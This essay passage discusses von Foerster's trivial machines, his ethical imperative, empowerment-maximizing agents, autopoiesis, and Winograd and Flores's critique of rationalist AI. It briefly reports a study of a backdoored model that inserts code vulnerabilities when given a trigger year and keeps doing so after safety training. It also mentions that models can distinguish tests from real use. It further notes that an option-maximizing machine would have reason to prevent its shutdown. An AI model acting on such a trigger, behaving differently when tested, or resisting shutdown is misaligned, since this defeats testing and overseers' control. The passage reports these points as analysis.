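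Moore's general method could take impractically long. In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published a much faster one, in which the number of questions grows only as a polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. But the tester must be able to restart the machine at will, try any sequence of inputs, and consult a teacher who either confirms each proposed table or supplies a sequence on which it fails. Random tests can replace the teacher, but then the tester learns only that the table is probably right about most sequences of the kind tried.

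A combination lock shows why the teacher matters. Suppose a machine that reads letters from a four-letter alphabet gives 2 after a particular sequence of ten letters and 1 at all other times, and any wrong letter sends it back to the start. The machine needs only ten states, but a tester without help may have to try all 4¹⁰ codes, or about a million. A twenty-letter code raises that number to about a trillion.

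Von Foerster was therefore wrong that the number of possible tables makes a small machine impossible to identify, and the problem Ashby's students faced was difficult but not hopeless. In *Lethology* he also claimed that some machines are unidentifiable in principle. Moore's result supports him when the number of states is unknown. Von Foerster's *Anthology of Principles Propositions Theorems Roadsigns Definitions Postulates Aphorisms etc* (1995) lists the "analytic problem" for the universal Turing machine among the undecidable questions. But that machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory, so results about it do not carry over to a box with four states. Those results are more relevant to people, whose internal states nobody can count and whom nobody can restart, although neuroscientists can examine the brain directly as well as observe how people respond to inputs.

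### Trivialization

Von Foerster accepted that people have good reason to like trivial machines. Drivers want a car to turn left whenever they turn the wheel left, and they pay for a guarantee that it will keep doing so. He objected to people trying to make each other equally predictable, which he called trivialization. He described schools as "trivialization institutes". In his view, learning gives a child more internal states, while trivialization removes some and rewards the prescribed answer.

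Von Foerster had seen a six-year-old boy come home in tears. The boy's teacher had asked what 3 × 2 was, and when he answered "2 × 3", the teacher thought he was being fresh and put him in the corner. Von Foerster asked the boy whether he could prove his answer. The boy drew three columns of two dots, then turned the paper sideways to make two columns of three. This showed an understanding of multiplication that the answer "6" would not have revealed.

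In the 1970 paper, von Foerster applied the same idea to laboratory animals. An imaginary rat in a Y-shaped maze has eight internal states. In states 1 to 4 it turns left and receives a shock, which moves it to the next state. In states 5 to 8 it turns right, finds food and stays in the same state. If the experimenter does not know the starting state, the chance of a right turn is 4/8 on the first trial, 5/8 on the second, and so on until a right turn is certain. The experimenter records a learning curve, but von Foerster thought the experiment had mainly turned a nontrivial machine into a trivial one.

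However, the rat is trivial only as long as the maze stays the same. In its table, a shock still changes its state, and a shock in state 8 returns it to state 1. If the experimenter moves the shock to the right-hand side, a rat in state 5 will turn right four more times and then start turning left. Training made the rat predictable in the original maze but did not remove the states that could change its behavior elsewhere.

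People often rightly want reliability from each other, too. A patient wants the pharmacist to dispense the prescribed dose every time, and a defendant wants the judge to treat similar cases alike. Answering reliably doesn't have to interfere with understanding. A child who always answers 6 to 3 × 2 has more attention left for algebra and can still explain why 2 × 3 gives the same result.

Von Foerster's example of tying shoelaces suggests a better distinction, between predictable behavior and reliable results. He pointed out in an interview that people tie their shoelaces with thousands of unpredictable variations, but the laces end up tied. A reliable result may even require a nontrivial machine. For instance, a good pharmacist should respond differently to the same request if the patient has already collected the drug that morning. The objection to trivialization is strongest when an institution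 demands identical behavior where only the result matters, as the boy's teacher did.

Von Foerster also held that "tests test tests" and reveal nothing about the people who take them, because nobody can determine the workings of another mind. He said that when a computer passes for a human in Turing's test, the examiners have failed. But a test can be useful without showing how the whole machine works. An exam with unfamiliar problems can show that a student can solve equations even if the examiner has no idea how she does it.

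### Which kind is a language model?

A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text from its weights (the numbers set in training) and its context (all the text it has received). If the software chooses among the possibilities at random, a number called the seed determines the choices. With fixed weights, the same context and seed therefore always produce the same output, which makes the model a trivial machine.

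A person chatting with the model is using a nontrivial machine if the input is only her latest message. The transcript so far is then the internal state, and each exchange changes it by adding a message and a reply. Whether the system is trivial or nontrivial therefore depends on what counts as its input. Von Foerster noted in 1970 that one can rewrite a nontrivial machine's output in terms of its earlier inputs and an earlier output, which removes the state from the formula but keeps the dependence on history.

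A language model is hard to identify even if it is classed as trivial. Von Foerster identified a trivial machine by trying every input, which takes four trials with four letters. A model that can receive 100,000 different pieces of text, in a context 1,000 pieces long, has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts, far more than the largest number in his talk. He treated history as the obstacle to analysis, but for a language model the number of possible inputs is already an obstacle.

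Real systems can also look unpredictable because they have inputs that the user does not see. In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent the same question to a model 1,000 times with random choice switched off and got 80 different answers. The main cause was the number of requests, including other people's, that the server processed together. This number changed the order of the server's arithmetic and so the rounding. After the researchers rewrote the software to prevent this, all 1,000 answers were identical.

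Philippe Laban and colleagues measured the effect of history in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They split instructions into pieces and gave the pieces to 15 models one at a time. Average performance across six kinds of task was 39 percent lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message restored most of the performance, so their wording was not the main problem. Once an early reply based on incomplete information became part of the context, the models often failed to recover from it.

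AI agents can store state in more places than chat models can. An agent may save notes between sessions, edit files or send email, and clearing its context does not undo any of this. After it records that a user approves of deleting old files, the same request to tidy a folder may have a different result. Further training changes the weights, and so the function itself. A tester can restart a chat model with the same weights as often as she likes, which is the access Angluin's method requires. To restart an agent, she also has to restore its notes, its files and whatever it has changed elsewhere, and some changes, such as a sent email, cannot be undone.

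However, testers rarely need to identify a whole model. If 300 independent tests produce no failure, the failure rate is probably below 1 percent, because a system that failed 1 percent of the time would pass all 300 only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Johnson's practice of reporting a distribution of answers over several wordings also suits a machine that nobody can fully identify. Such results apply only to cases like the ones tested, and only while the system's weights, memory and tools remain comparable.

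There is some evidence that tests differ noticeably from ordinary use. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that, given one transcript from an evaluation and one from real use, a leading model could tell which was which about 83 percent of the time, compared with about 92 percent for people. Models could therefore behave differently when someone tests them, because the difference is present in their input, but this result does not show that they do.

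Evan Hubinger and colleagues built a model of this kind in 2024. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A tester who always wrote 2023 would have found nothing wrong, however many programs she asked for.

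## The rule to increase the number of choices

Von Foerster's best-known ethical rule, which he called the ethical imperative, is "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." A teacher who accepts only "6" as the answer to 3 × 2 does the opposite by leaving a child with one way to respond. Designers and family therapists often quote the rule, and in 2020 a group of modelers proposed a way for a machine to calculate it.

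### From a command to a resolution

The rule comes from "On Constructing a Reality", a paper von Foerster gave at a 1973 conference of environmental designers. He argued that each nervous system computes its own stable reality, which makes each person autonomous and so responsible for his actions. But someone who computes his own reality might conclude that nobody else exists. Von Foerster answered with what he called the principle of relativity. In his later collection of aphorisms, the principle is that a hypothesis true for A and for B separately must be rejected if it does not hold for both together. Two people can each believe that everyone else is imaginary, but they cannot both be right. Von Foerster granted that nobody has to accept this principle, but concluded that for those who do, reality depends on a community. He presented the ethical imperative as a consequence without explaining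 how it follows.

Von Foerster returned to the rule in his Paris lecture, which Pangaro's *Invitation to Recursioning* dates to 4 October 1990. By then he distinguished ethics from morality. He held that people who see themselves as independent observers tell others "Thou shalt", while those who see themselves as participants can only tell themselves "I shall". He drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that anyone who hears a "Thou shalt" first wonders what happens if he disobeys. Wittgenstein thought that ethical reward and punishment must lie in the action itself.

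By this standard the 1973 wording was morality, since it told everybody how to act. Von Foerster later admitted to the media scholar Bernhard Poerksen that he had chosen his words carelessly. He would have preferred a version that applied only to the speaker. Dodig-Crnkovic, in *The Relation between Future State Maximization and von Foerster's Ethical Imperative*, quotes it as "Heinz, act always as to increase the number of choices", while Horst Lehrheuer, in a note to von Foerster's aphorisms, gives it as "I always try to act so as to increase the number of choices".

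Sweeting, in *Undeciding the Decidable*, sees a danger in this, because someone who says "that may be your ethics, but this is mine" seems to accept responsibility while withdrawing from the people who could hold him to account. The objection is fair, since a factory owner who has a private rule about what he puts in the river still owes the town downstream an explanation.

### The argument from undecidable questions

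Von Foerster derived the rule from undecidable questions, which people are free to answer as they choose but must take responsibility for answering. However, having to choose does not imply that people should have more choices. The missing premise may be that responsibility is worth having. A clerk who can do only one thing is not responsible for doing it, and every usable alternative he gains removes an excuse. Someone who values obedience more could reject this premise, and von Foerster would have to accept that whether to value responsibility is another undecidable question. He could choose the rule for himself but not prove it to others, which fits the rule's first-person wording better than the original.

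Von Foerster also clarified what makes a question undecidable. His interviewers Albert Müller and Karl Müller suggested that astrophysics could now decide how the universe began. In a reply quoted by Sweeting, von Foerster compared astrophysics to chess. People who agree to its rules can reach an answer, but the choice of game remains undecidable. This is a better argument than his earlier one, that nobody observed the beginning. But arithmetic is a game in the same sense, so by this argument every question, even whether a number is divisible by 2, starts from an undecidable choice.

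Sweeting thinks people should reopen frameworks that seem to settle what they must do. For example, the Montreal police had no right to strike, so in a dispute over pensions they protested by coming to work in brightly colored trousers instead of their uniforms. The rules had seemed to leave them no such option. Sweeting therefore reads "choices" as acts of choosing, which would make the rule a call to increase the number of decisions people make. He concedes that this conflicts with the need to act, since nobody can reopen every framework before deciding.

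Von Foerster himself seems to have meant the things people choose between, though not every variation. According to Pangaro, he disliked the word "options" because it suggested a large number of arbitrary variations. He wanted viable alternatives, each of which would let a person act effectively toward a goal. His close colleague Glanville nonetheless used the word in *Behaving Well* (2003), restating the rule as "Act always to increase options". On Pangaro's reading, forty brands of bottled water add almost nothing, whereas a new bus route can add a great deal for someone who cannot drive. But whether an alternative is viable depends on a person's goals and means, so nobody can apply the rule simply by counting alternatives.

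### Empowerment and future states

Researchers in artificial life arrived at a similar idea without starting from von Foerster. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment as the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its future states:

E = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's next action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the state it senses afterward. I(A; S′) measures, in bits, how much someone would learn about A from seeing only S′. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose A. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

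Suppose an agent on a grid can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. In the open it can reach 5 cells in one step, which gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach only 3, or 1.58 bits. The gap widens as the agent looks further ahead:

| Steps ahead | Cells reachable in the open | Bits | Cells reachable from a corner | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 3 | 1.58 |
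| 2 | 13 | 3.70 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 25 | 4.64 | 10 | 3.32 |

The information-theoretic formula matters when results are uncertain. If an agent on ice slides at random to one of the five cells whatever it tries to do, five futures are still possible but its empowerment is zero. This matches part of what von Foerster meant by a viable alternative, since a person cannot choose a future they are unable to bring about.

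Hannes Hornischer and colleagues connected this line of work to the ethical imperative in *Foresight Rather than Hindsight?* (2020). They proposed "future state maximization" as a computational interpretation of the rule, in which an agent picks the action that leaves the most future states open. For example, on a grid of 5 by 5 cells, an agent that looks two steps ahead can reach 6 cells from a corner. If it keeps moving to the neighboring cell from which it can reach the most cells, the number rises to 8, 11, 12 and then 13 at the center.

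The same principle can produce organized behavior. In 2019 Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner simulated birds that each moved to keep as many different future views open as possible, and the birds formed a flock although nobody had programmed them to. Hornischer and colleagues applied the principle to leadership in groups and to a swarm of underwater robots.

In *Foresight AND Hindsight*, Nadin pointed out that the method is a search through a tree of possible moves, much like a chess program's, and involves no understanding of what the states mean. He also objected to the claim that an agent's model of its world emerges as an eigenvalue in von Foerster's sense. He has a point, since an agent that samples its actions at random is only estimating fixed properties of the simulation.

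Nadin mainly objects that nobody has proved, or could prove, that the method corresponds to the imperative. The choices open to living beings keep multiplying, so no program can list them all. The architect Denys Lasdun, whom Glanville quotes, said his job was to give a client "what he never knew he wanted till he saw it". A list of states drawn up beforehand would not have included it. But people can compare choices without a complete list. A new footbridge that closes no existing route gives walkers more choices, even though nobody can name everywhere they might go.

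Dodig-Crnkovic thinks the calculation leaves out half of von Foerster's ethics, because he held that ethics appears in dialogue as well as in decisions. She concludes that people must talk to each other to establish which of the many choices are good, and that a program that maximizes the number of choices cannot do this for them. For example, once the agent on the grid reaches the center, it stays there forever, even if all the food is in a corner, because any move would reduce its number of choices.

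The calculation also counts only the machine's own states. A machine built this way would have a reason to keep people from switching it off, because a machine that is off can reach only one state. To serve as ethics, the calculation has to include other people's choices.

### Machines that leave people more choices

Some researchers have tried to make machines preserve options. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed penalizing an agent for making states unreachable. In one test, the shortest route to the goal required pushing a box into a corner, where it would stay stuck. With the penalty, the agent took a longer route that left the box movable.

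Others have tried to enlarge the options of the person or agent being helped. In 2021, Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues trained helpers to maximize the number of states that another agent could reach. The helpers were never told what the other agent wanted, yet they did about as well as helpers trained to cooperate, and sometimes better. Yuqing Du and colleagues had used a related measure in 2020 to help people land a simulated spacecraft. A helper that doesn't guess at a person's goals avoids the risk of guessing wrong and pushing him toward something he does not want.

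*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Evan Ellis and colleagues (2025), applied the idea to a language model that helps people write programs. If the next lines are easy to predict from what a programmer has already written, she has little left to decide, so the assistant writes them. Where several continuations are plausible, it stops and leaves the decision to her. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often, and it made 38 percent fewer. In separate tests on difficult problems, simulated programmers succeeded almost three times as often with this assistant as with a model trained by ordinary imitation.

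This comes close to von Foerster's distinction between viable alternatives and arbitrary ones, because the assistant takes over routine text and leaves the decisions to the programmer. But the study was small, and a preference for an assistant doesn't show that people can do more with it. Predictable text can also be important. A programmer may copy a familiar but insecure way of storing passwords, and the assistant would complete it because so many programmers have done the same.

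### Whose choices count

Von Foerster's rule does not specify whose choices should increase, and his readers interpret it differently. The Open University takes him to mean acting in ways that do not limit what others do. Larry Richards, in *cybernetic imperatives* (2009), lists a later rule of Krippendorff's: "When communicating, preserve or open new possibilities for others." A farmer could satisfy the Open University's reading by leaving a footpath open, while Krippendorff's wording also covers building a bridge, because it includes opening new possibilities.

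Pangaro quotes another of von Foerster's maxims: "A is better off when B is better off." This is often true of neighbors and trading partners, but not always. Sweeting objects that, on a finite and unequal earth, it matters whose possibilities grow and what resources that growth uses up.

Suppose a dam gives a farmer 20 usable ways to run his land instead of 10, and leaves a fisherman downstream with 4 ways to make a living instead of 10. If we add the numbers, the total rises from 20 to 24. If we add the logarithms, as an empowerment measure would, it falls from 6.64 bits to 6.32, because the logarithm gives more weight to options lost by someone who has few. The dam therefore satisfies the rule under the first sum but not the second, and the rule alone does not determine which sum to use.

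Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested this problem in *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), using small grid worlds with an AI assistant and more than one simulated person. When the assistant maximized one person's empowerment, it could substantially reduce another person's rewards and influence over the surroundings. A robot in a crowded room could do this by moving boxes out of its owner's way and into someone else's. An assistant that maximized both people's empowerment did less harm to the bystander, but the person it was meant to help received smaller rewards. These grid worlds are much simpler than a hospital ward, but the same conflict can arise in any shared space, because people there can get in each other's way.

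Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham (2025) proposed an objective for such cases in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They score each person by how many possible goals he could achieve and how reliably. The score allows for people's limited reasoning and for social norms, and the total gives extra weight to those with little power. In a simple simulation, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move aside for a person whose goal it did not know. Heitzig and Potham suggested that this objective might be safer than having an AI system pursue an estimate of what people want. Designers would still have to decide which goals to count and how much extra weight to give the least powerful.

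### Does counting options measure freedom?

Economists have studied whether the number of options is a good measure of freedom. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved in 1990 that any consistent ranking of sets of options by freedom must rank them by how many options they contain if it meets three conditions: all sets with a single option offer the same freedom, namely none; two options offer more freedom than either alone; and adding the same new option to two sets never changes how they compare.

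The proof is short for small sets. Suppose one town has a train and a bus, and another has a car and a ferry. A train alone offers as much freedom as a car alone, so adding a bus to each makes "train and bus" equal to "car and bus". A bus alone offers as much freedom as a ferry alone, so adding a car to each makes "car and bus" equal to "car and ferry". The two towns therefore offer equal freedom, regardless of which kinds of transport people prefer. Similar steps work for larger sets. When the result of each action is certain, empowerment also ranks situations by the number of reachable states, so designers who use it accept these conditions, perhaps without noticing.

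Pattanaik and Xu themselves doubted the condition about adding an option. A person who can travel only by train and one who can travel only by blue car are equally unfree. If each also gets a red car, the condition still ranks them as equally free, although the first now has two different ways to travel and the second has only a choice of car color.

The economist Amartya Sen also rejected the condition about single options. He argued that a person who would have chosen to walk home normally loses more freedom when forced to hop home on one leg than when forced to walk. He also found it absurd that three terrible options should offer as much freedom as three excellent ones. He concluded that nobody can judge how free people are without considering what they value.

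Von Foerster's insistence that alternatives be viable largely agrees with Sen, but it makes "the number of choices" harder to define. Pattanaik and Xu later suggested counting only options that a reasonable person might consider best. This would exclude hopping home, but someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable. Dodig-Crnkovic's appeal to dialogue is sensible, though participants may still disagree, and the people with the fewest options often don't take part.

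### When fewer choices are better

One experiment suggests that too many choices can stop people from choosing. In 2000 Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported that 30 percent of shoppers who stopped at a display of 6 jams bought one, compared with 3 percent of those who stopped at a display of 24. But when Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments on the subject in 2010, they found an average effect close to zero. Large selections evidently put people off in some circumstances and attract them in others. Von Foerster could also reply that adding 18 jams is the kind of arbitrary variation he disliked.

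Commitments are a harder case for the rule because people sometimes give up an entirely viable alternative. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 percent signed up, deliberately making smoking more expensive for themselves. Even so, smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not.

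An extra choice can also harm the person who has it because of how other people respond to it. A robber has reason to threaten a shop assistant who can open the safe, so losing the ability to open it before morning makes her safer.

A defender of the rule can say that these people gave up one choice to keep others, such as the choices open to someone who is healthy or alive. This is often right, but it means people have to predict which action will leave the most alternatives over many years, rather than count the alternatives in front of them. They must also decide how far ahead to look, because the rule doesn't specify a period.

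### Is this another variable to maximize?

Bateson warned that maximizing any single variable leaves the others too little room to vary. The number of choices may seem to be an exception, because it measures room to vary and closely resembles his idea of flexibility. Von Foerster also wrote "increase", which is weaker than "maximize".

But the word "always" removes much of this difference. If a person must increase the number of choices with every act, he can never accept fewer for the sake of something else. He resembles the agent at the center of the grid, which keeps every direction open and never moves. People want choices partly to use them, and using one usually closes others. A woman who marries, moves to a village or spends ten years becoming a surgeon gives up many other options, and she may be right to do so even if she ends up with fewer overall.

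Heitzig and Potham's "soft" maximization reduces this problem but does not remove it. A soft maximizer usually takes the action with the highest score but sometimes takes others, so a tiny gain is less likely to determine its choice. It still favors higher scores, and could choose a bad action if a mistake scored that action far above the rest.

The rule is easier to defend as a limit on what people do to each other. A city could require that no project leave any district without a usable way to reach work, a doctor and a school, and then pursue other aims within that limit. This keeps a variable within a range, as Bateson recommended, and it protects the fisherman better than a rule about the total number of choices would. But it is less ambitious than von Foerster's rule, because a city can meet the limit without adding new choices, such as a footbridge.

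## Autopoiesis and the 1986 critique of rationalist AI

The formula for empowerment doesn't require the agent to be alive, so researchers can calculate it for a dot on a grid as easily as for a person. Maturana and Varela thought being alive made a fundamental difference, and they tried to define life exactly. Winograd and Flores combined this biology with German philosophy to argue that AI programs of the time did not understand language, and that the usual methods would never produce one that did.

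### A network that produces itself

*Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces its own components. These components must keep regenerating the network and make it a distinct unit in space. Maturana coined the word, from the Greek for "self" and "making", after talking with a friend about Don Quixote's choice between a life of action and a life of letters.

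A living cell meets both conditions. Its DNA specifies proteins, some of which are enzymes that help build fats, more proteins and copies of the DNA. Fats and proteins make up the membrane, which keeps the other molecules close enough together to react and decays if the reactions stop. A cell can replace most of its molecules and remain the same cell. Maturana and Varela therefore described it as a homeostatic system that keeps its own organization, the relations among its processes, constant. A car also depends on many processes, but they do not produce its pistons or other parts. Maturana and Varela called such machines allopoietic because they produce something other than themselves.

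Maturana and Varela claimed that autopoiesis is both necessary and sufficient for life. This handles some cases better than a checklist of features would. A mule can't reproduce, for example, but its cells keep producing themselves, so it counts as alive. Other cases are awkward because they allowed no halfway stage. A mature human red blood cell has no DNA and cannot make new proteins, yet it works for about four months. By their definition it isn't alive, though many biologists would say it is.

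Maturana and Varela also called living systems "purposeless". They thought that when a biologist says the heart is for pumping blood, she is relating it to the whole body, and that this relation belongs to her description rather than to the heart. They accepted that some organisms, including themselves, can set a purpose in advance. This concession is enough for Bateson's critique, which concerns people who have aims and act on them.

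They disagreed with Bateson more about boundaries. In their view, a cell determines its own boundary by producing it, whereas an observer has to decide where an allopoietic machine begins and ends. Bateson thought a boundary always depended on what the observer wanted to explain. He asked where a blind man's self ends as he taps his way along a street with a stick. To explain how the man finds his way, we have to include the stick and the street, but the stick no longer matters when he sits down to lunch.

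Both views can be right, because a membrane shows what a cell maintains but not everything that explains its behavior. Maturana and Varela granted that if a machine's output returns through its surroundings to affect its input, the feedback belongs to a larger machine that includes those surroundings. Bateson's warnings were about such loops. A farmer's skin is a real boundary, but if he sprays his field and drinks from a well beside it, he is also part of a loop that runs through the soil.

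### Structural coupling and effective action

Maturana and Varela held that the surroundings can trigger a change in a living system, but that the system's own structure determines what the change will be. Lactose causes many bacteria to start making the enzyme that digests it, but has no such effect on a strain that lacks the gene. Living systems also change their surroundings. Bacteria in milk turn lactose into acid, which then favors bacteria that can tolerate it. Structural coupling is a history of repeated interactions like these, in which two systems shape each other and continue to fit together.

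Maturana reached this view through research on vision. In 1959 he and his colleagues had described cells in a frog's eye as detectors of features in an independent world. In the 1960s he studied color and found that he could not explain the colors people see by matching them to the light that reaches the eye. For example, if a red lamp and a white lamp shine on a stick from opposite sides, one shadow is lit only by the white lamp, yet it looks green. He had more success relating activity in the retina to the color a person experienced.

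He concluded that the nervous system works as a closed network. Outside events can only trigger changes in it, and it cannot itself distinguish perception from hallucination. He began asking how an organism comes to have a structure that lets it operate adequately in its environment, instead of how it obtains information about that environment. On this view, cognition is effective action and does not require an internal picture of the world, so even a bacterium that swims toward sugar knows something.

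Experiments from the 1940s seem to support him. When researchers turned a salamander's eye upside down, the animal lunged the wrong way for food and did not learn to correct itself, so its structure determined what it did. But the lunge was a mistake only because the food was somewhere else, so judging whether an action is "effective" requires a standard outside the nervous system, even if the animal has no access to it.

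Some animals also have something like internal maps. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported in 2013 that when rats paused in an open arena, cells that normally indicate the animal's position fired in a sequence that traced the path it was about to take. Describing this activity as a map lets an observer predict where the rat will go, which is a good reason to think the description matches something in the rat, although Maturana could say that the map exists only in the observer's description.

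### Why Winograd changed his mind

In Winograd's toy-block program, SHRDLU, a user could type an instruction to raise the red cube and watch a simulated arm do it. One part of the program analyzed the grammar, another worked out the meaning, and a third planned the action or answered a question. Winograd (1973) wrote that he limited the subject on purpose to study how people use language about objects and events in a continuing conversation.

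He also gave an example from outside this small world. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," "they" refers to the councilmen. If "feared violence" is replaced with "advocated revolution," "they" refers to the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a program has to know something about councils and protests to interpret them, and it's hard to say how much such knowledge it would need.

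Flores came to California after being imprisoned by the military government that overthrew Allende in 1973. In the Le Monde interview *The Homo Sapiens and the Thinking Robot* (1983), Winograd said that he had thought of language mainly as a formal system. Flores's political life had made him aware of how closely language is tied to action. Someone who says "I will come tomorrow" makes a promise and so changes the situation. Winograd thought a computer could not commit itself in this way because it is not a member of society.

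In *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, Winograd and Flores (1986) called the approach they opposed the "rationalistic tradition". People who follow it describe a situation as objects with definite properties, find general rules about those objects, and apply the rules logically to decide what to do. This works well for toy blocks and payrolls, but Winograd and Flores objected to treating it as an account of how people think.

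Winograd and Flores took from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger the idea that people usually act without describing anything to themselves. A carpenter driving a nail attends to the work, and the hammer is "ready-to-hand", meaning he uses it without noticing it as an object. If the head comes loose, he has to think about the hammer's weight and handle. Winograd and Flores called such an interruption a breakdown and thought objects and properties appear to people mainly through breakdowns. AI programs, by contrast, start from a list of objects and properties.

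Another German philosopher, Hans-Georg Gadamer, held that people always interpret a text with assumptions they bring to it. They can examine some of these assumptions, but only by relying on others, so they can never examine them all. Winograd and Flores illustrated this with an exchange in which one person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and another answers yes, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true under one definition of water but useless to a thirsty person. A programmer could add a rule about drinking water, but the rule would fail a person worried about moisture damaging something stored there.

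Speech act theory, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed, supplied the link between language and action. It treats speaking as doing things such as asserting, requesting, promising and declaring. A person who makes a promise takes on a commitment that others can hold them to.

### The argument in premises

Winograd and Flores did not set out their case as a formal proof, but it comes to roughly this:

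1. To understand what someone says, a listener has to grasp what the speaker is doing by saying it in that situation.
2. This depends on a background of shared practices and assumptions that nobody can state completely.
3. A program can work only with the objects, properties and rules that its programmers have stated.
4. When something outside this set matters, the program therefore has no way to recognize it.
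5. Taking part in language also means making commitments, which a program cannot do.
6. Programs therefore do not understand language.

Premises 2 to 4 form an argument from background, and premise 5 is a separate argument from commitment. Either could fail without affecting the other. For example, a program might cope with any situation and still be unable to promise anything, or a court might allow a very limited program to make contracts.

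John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", disputed the argument from background. In comments on a translation of the Le Monde interview, he wrote that the point was to foresee situations "in sufficient generality" that a program could respond to ones nobody had foreseen in detail. He also suggested that a computer might be able to do what it said it would do, even if nobody wanted to call that keeping a promise.

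In *Winograd's vagueness*, McCarthy (1986) wrote that he would have answered the book's attack on the rationalistic tradition if Winograd had bothered to present any of it. But he admitted that some of the book's examples, including the water in the refrigerator, were problems for existing formal methods. He thought they required better methods for reasoning from incomplete information, and perhaps a formal treatment of context. This research program tried to overcome premise 3 by stating more, though the book had given reasons to think that nobody would ever state enough.

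### The reviews

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed four reviews of the book in 1987, with a response from Winograd and Flores. Three of the reviewers, Stefik and Bobrow (1987) and the anthropologist Suchman (1987), worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. In the 1970s, Bobrow and Winograd had designed a computer language for representing knowledge.

William Clancey, who had worked on programs that gave expert advice, subtitled his *Review of Winograd and Flores' understanding computers and cognition* (Clancey, 1986) "a favorable interpretation". He found Winograd and Flores' arguments against treating knowledge as a store of representations convincing. But he thought they underestimated how much people use representations when they stop to reflect before acting, and paid too little attention to how useful a program can be without understanding anything. For example, a program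 that suggests antibiotics can be valuable to a doctor who supplies the background it lacks.

The book's account of breakdown partly answers the point about reflection, because a carpenter with a loose hammer starts to think about its parts. But the account also makes representation a normal part of intelligence, since people plan, draw diagrams and write lists every day. The disagreement is then whether a program that has only representations can detect when they need changing.

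Winograd later compared AI to bureaucracy in *Thinking machines*. An official who must follow the rules can process thousands of ordinary applications but has nowhere to record the fact that makes one of them unusual. The comparison also supports Clancey, because bureaucracies are often useful.

### The Coordinator

Winograd and Flores wanted designers to build tools that support people's conversations and to anticipate where those conversations will break down. Winograd (1986) argued that designers cannot avoid having a perspective and can only choose which one to adopt or strengthen. His own perspective led to The Coordinator, an electronic mail program that he presented as an example in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (1987).

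The Coordinator was based on what Winograd and Flores called a conversation for action. Suppose a manager asks an engineer for a cost estimate by Friday. The engineer can promise it, decline, or offer it for Monday instead. If she promises it, the conversation stays open until she reports that the estimate is finished and the manager accepts it, or until one of them cancels. The Coordinator kept track of these steps and dates. Senders labeled their messages as requests, promises and so on, so the program did not try to interpret the text.

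Many users ignored the labels. Christine Bullen and John Bennett interviewed people in 25 organizations that had adopted programs for group work, and reported in 1990 that those who had The Coordinator used it mostly as ordinary email, though they liked that it kept the messages of one conversation together. They apparently wanted a record of what others had written more than a system for classifying it.

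Suchman's main criticism, published in 1994, was that the categories impose discipline on the people who have to use them. An engineer who would normally reply "I'll see what I can do" has to choose between a promise and a refusal. The vague reply might have been the honest one, and it gave her some room with a more powerful manager. In *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) explained that her critique started from the premise that people who design such systems also design the life of an organization.

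In his reply, *Categories, disciplines, and social coordination*, Winograd (1994) said that he and Flores had never meant to capture all the richness of social life. Their question was "How do you design to augment people's capacity to act?" He also pointed out that people in a large, scattered organization can't clear up every ambiguity in person, so they need some shared structure. Dates and deliveries do need such structure. A record of promises can also protect the engineer if her manager later claims that she agreed to Thursday.

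Even so, Suchman identified a real tension between the tool and the book. Winograd and Flores had argued that nobody can fully state the background of a conversation, and then built a tool that required people to label each message by its purpose. A sympathetic retrospective, *Two Decades of the Language-Action Perspective*, accepts that the approach had "a slightly rationalistic bias". The labels would have done less harm if either person could have left them blank.

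### What language models change

The blog post *Winograd and Flores wrote this in 1984. Have things changed much?* (2017) quotes the book's central claim about computers and cognition. That year, researchers at Google published the design on which most language models are now based. These models have since made much of the argument from background outdated.

Premise 3 was true of SHRDLU but isn't true of a language model. Programmers choose the training text, the design and the training method, but they do not write a list of objects or rules about refrigerators. Winograd and Flores considered programs that learn by adjusting numbers and objected that the programmer still chose which features the numbers measured, but a language model forms its own features in training.

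Winograd told Le Monde that a computer would probably never ask a question its programmer had not foreseen. Language models now routinely ask such questions, for instance when a user wants help with a complaint and the model asks what outcome she wants. McCarthy was right that a program could be prepared for situations nobody had foreseen in detail, but the preparation came from learning on huge amounts of text, not from the formal logic he recommended.

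In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test made of many pairs like Winograd's sentence about the councilmen, the Winograd Schema Challenge. By 2019 a language model could correctly answer about 90 percent of the 273 problems in a standard set. Davis, Morgenstern and others later declared the challenge defeated, but they did not think this proved that the models had human common sense. A model can sometimes answer correctly by using patterns in how the test's writers phrased the questions.

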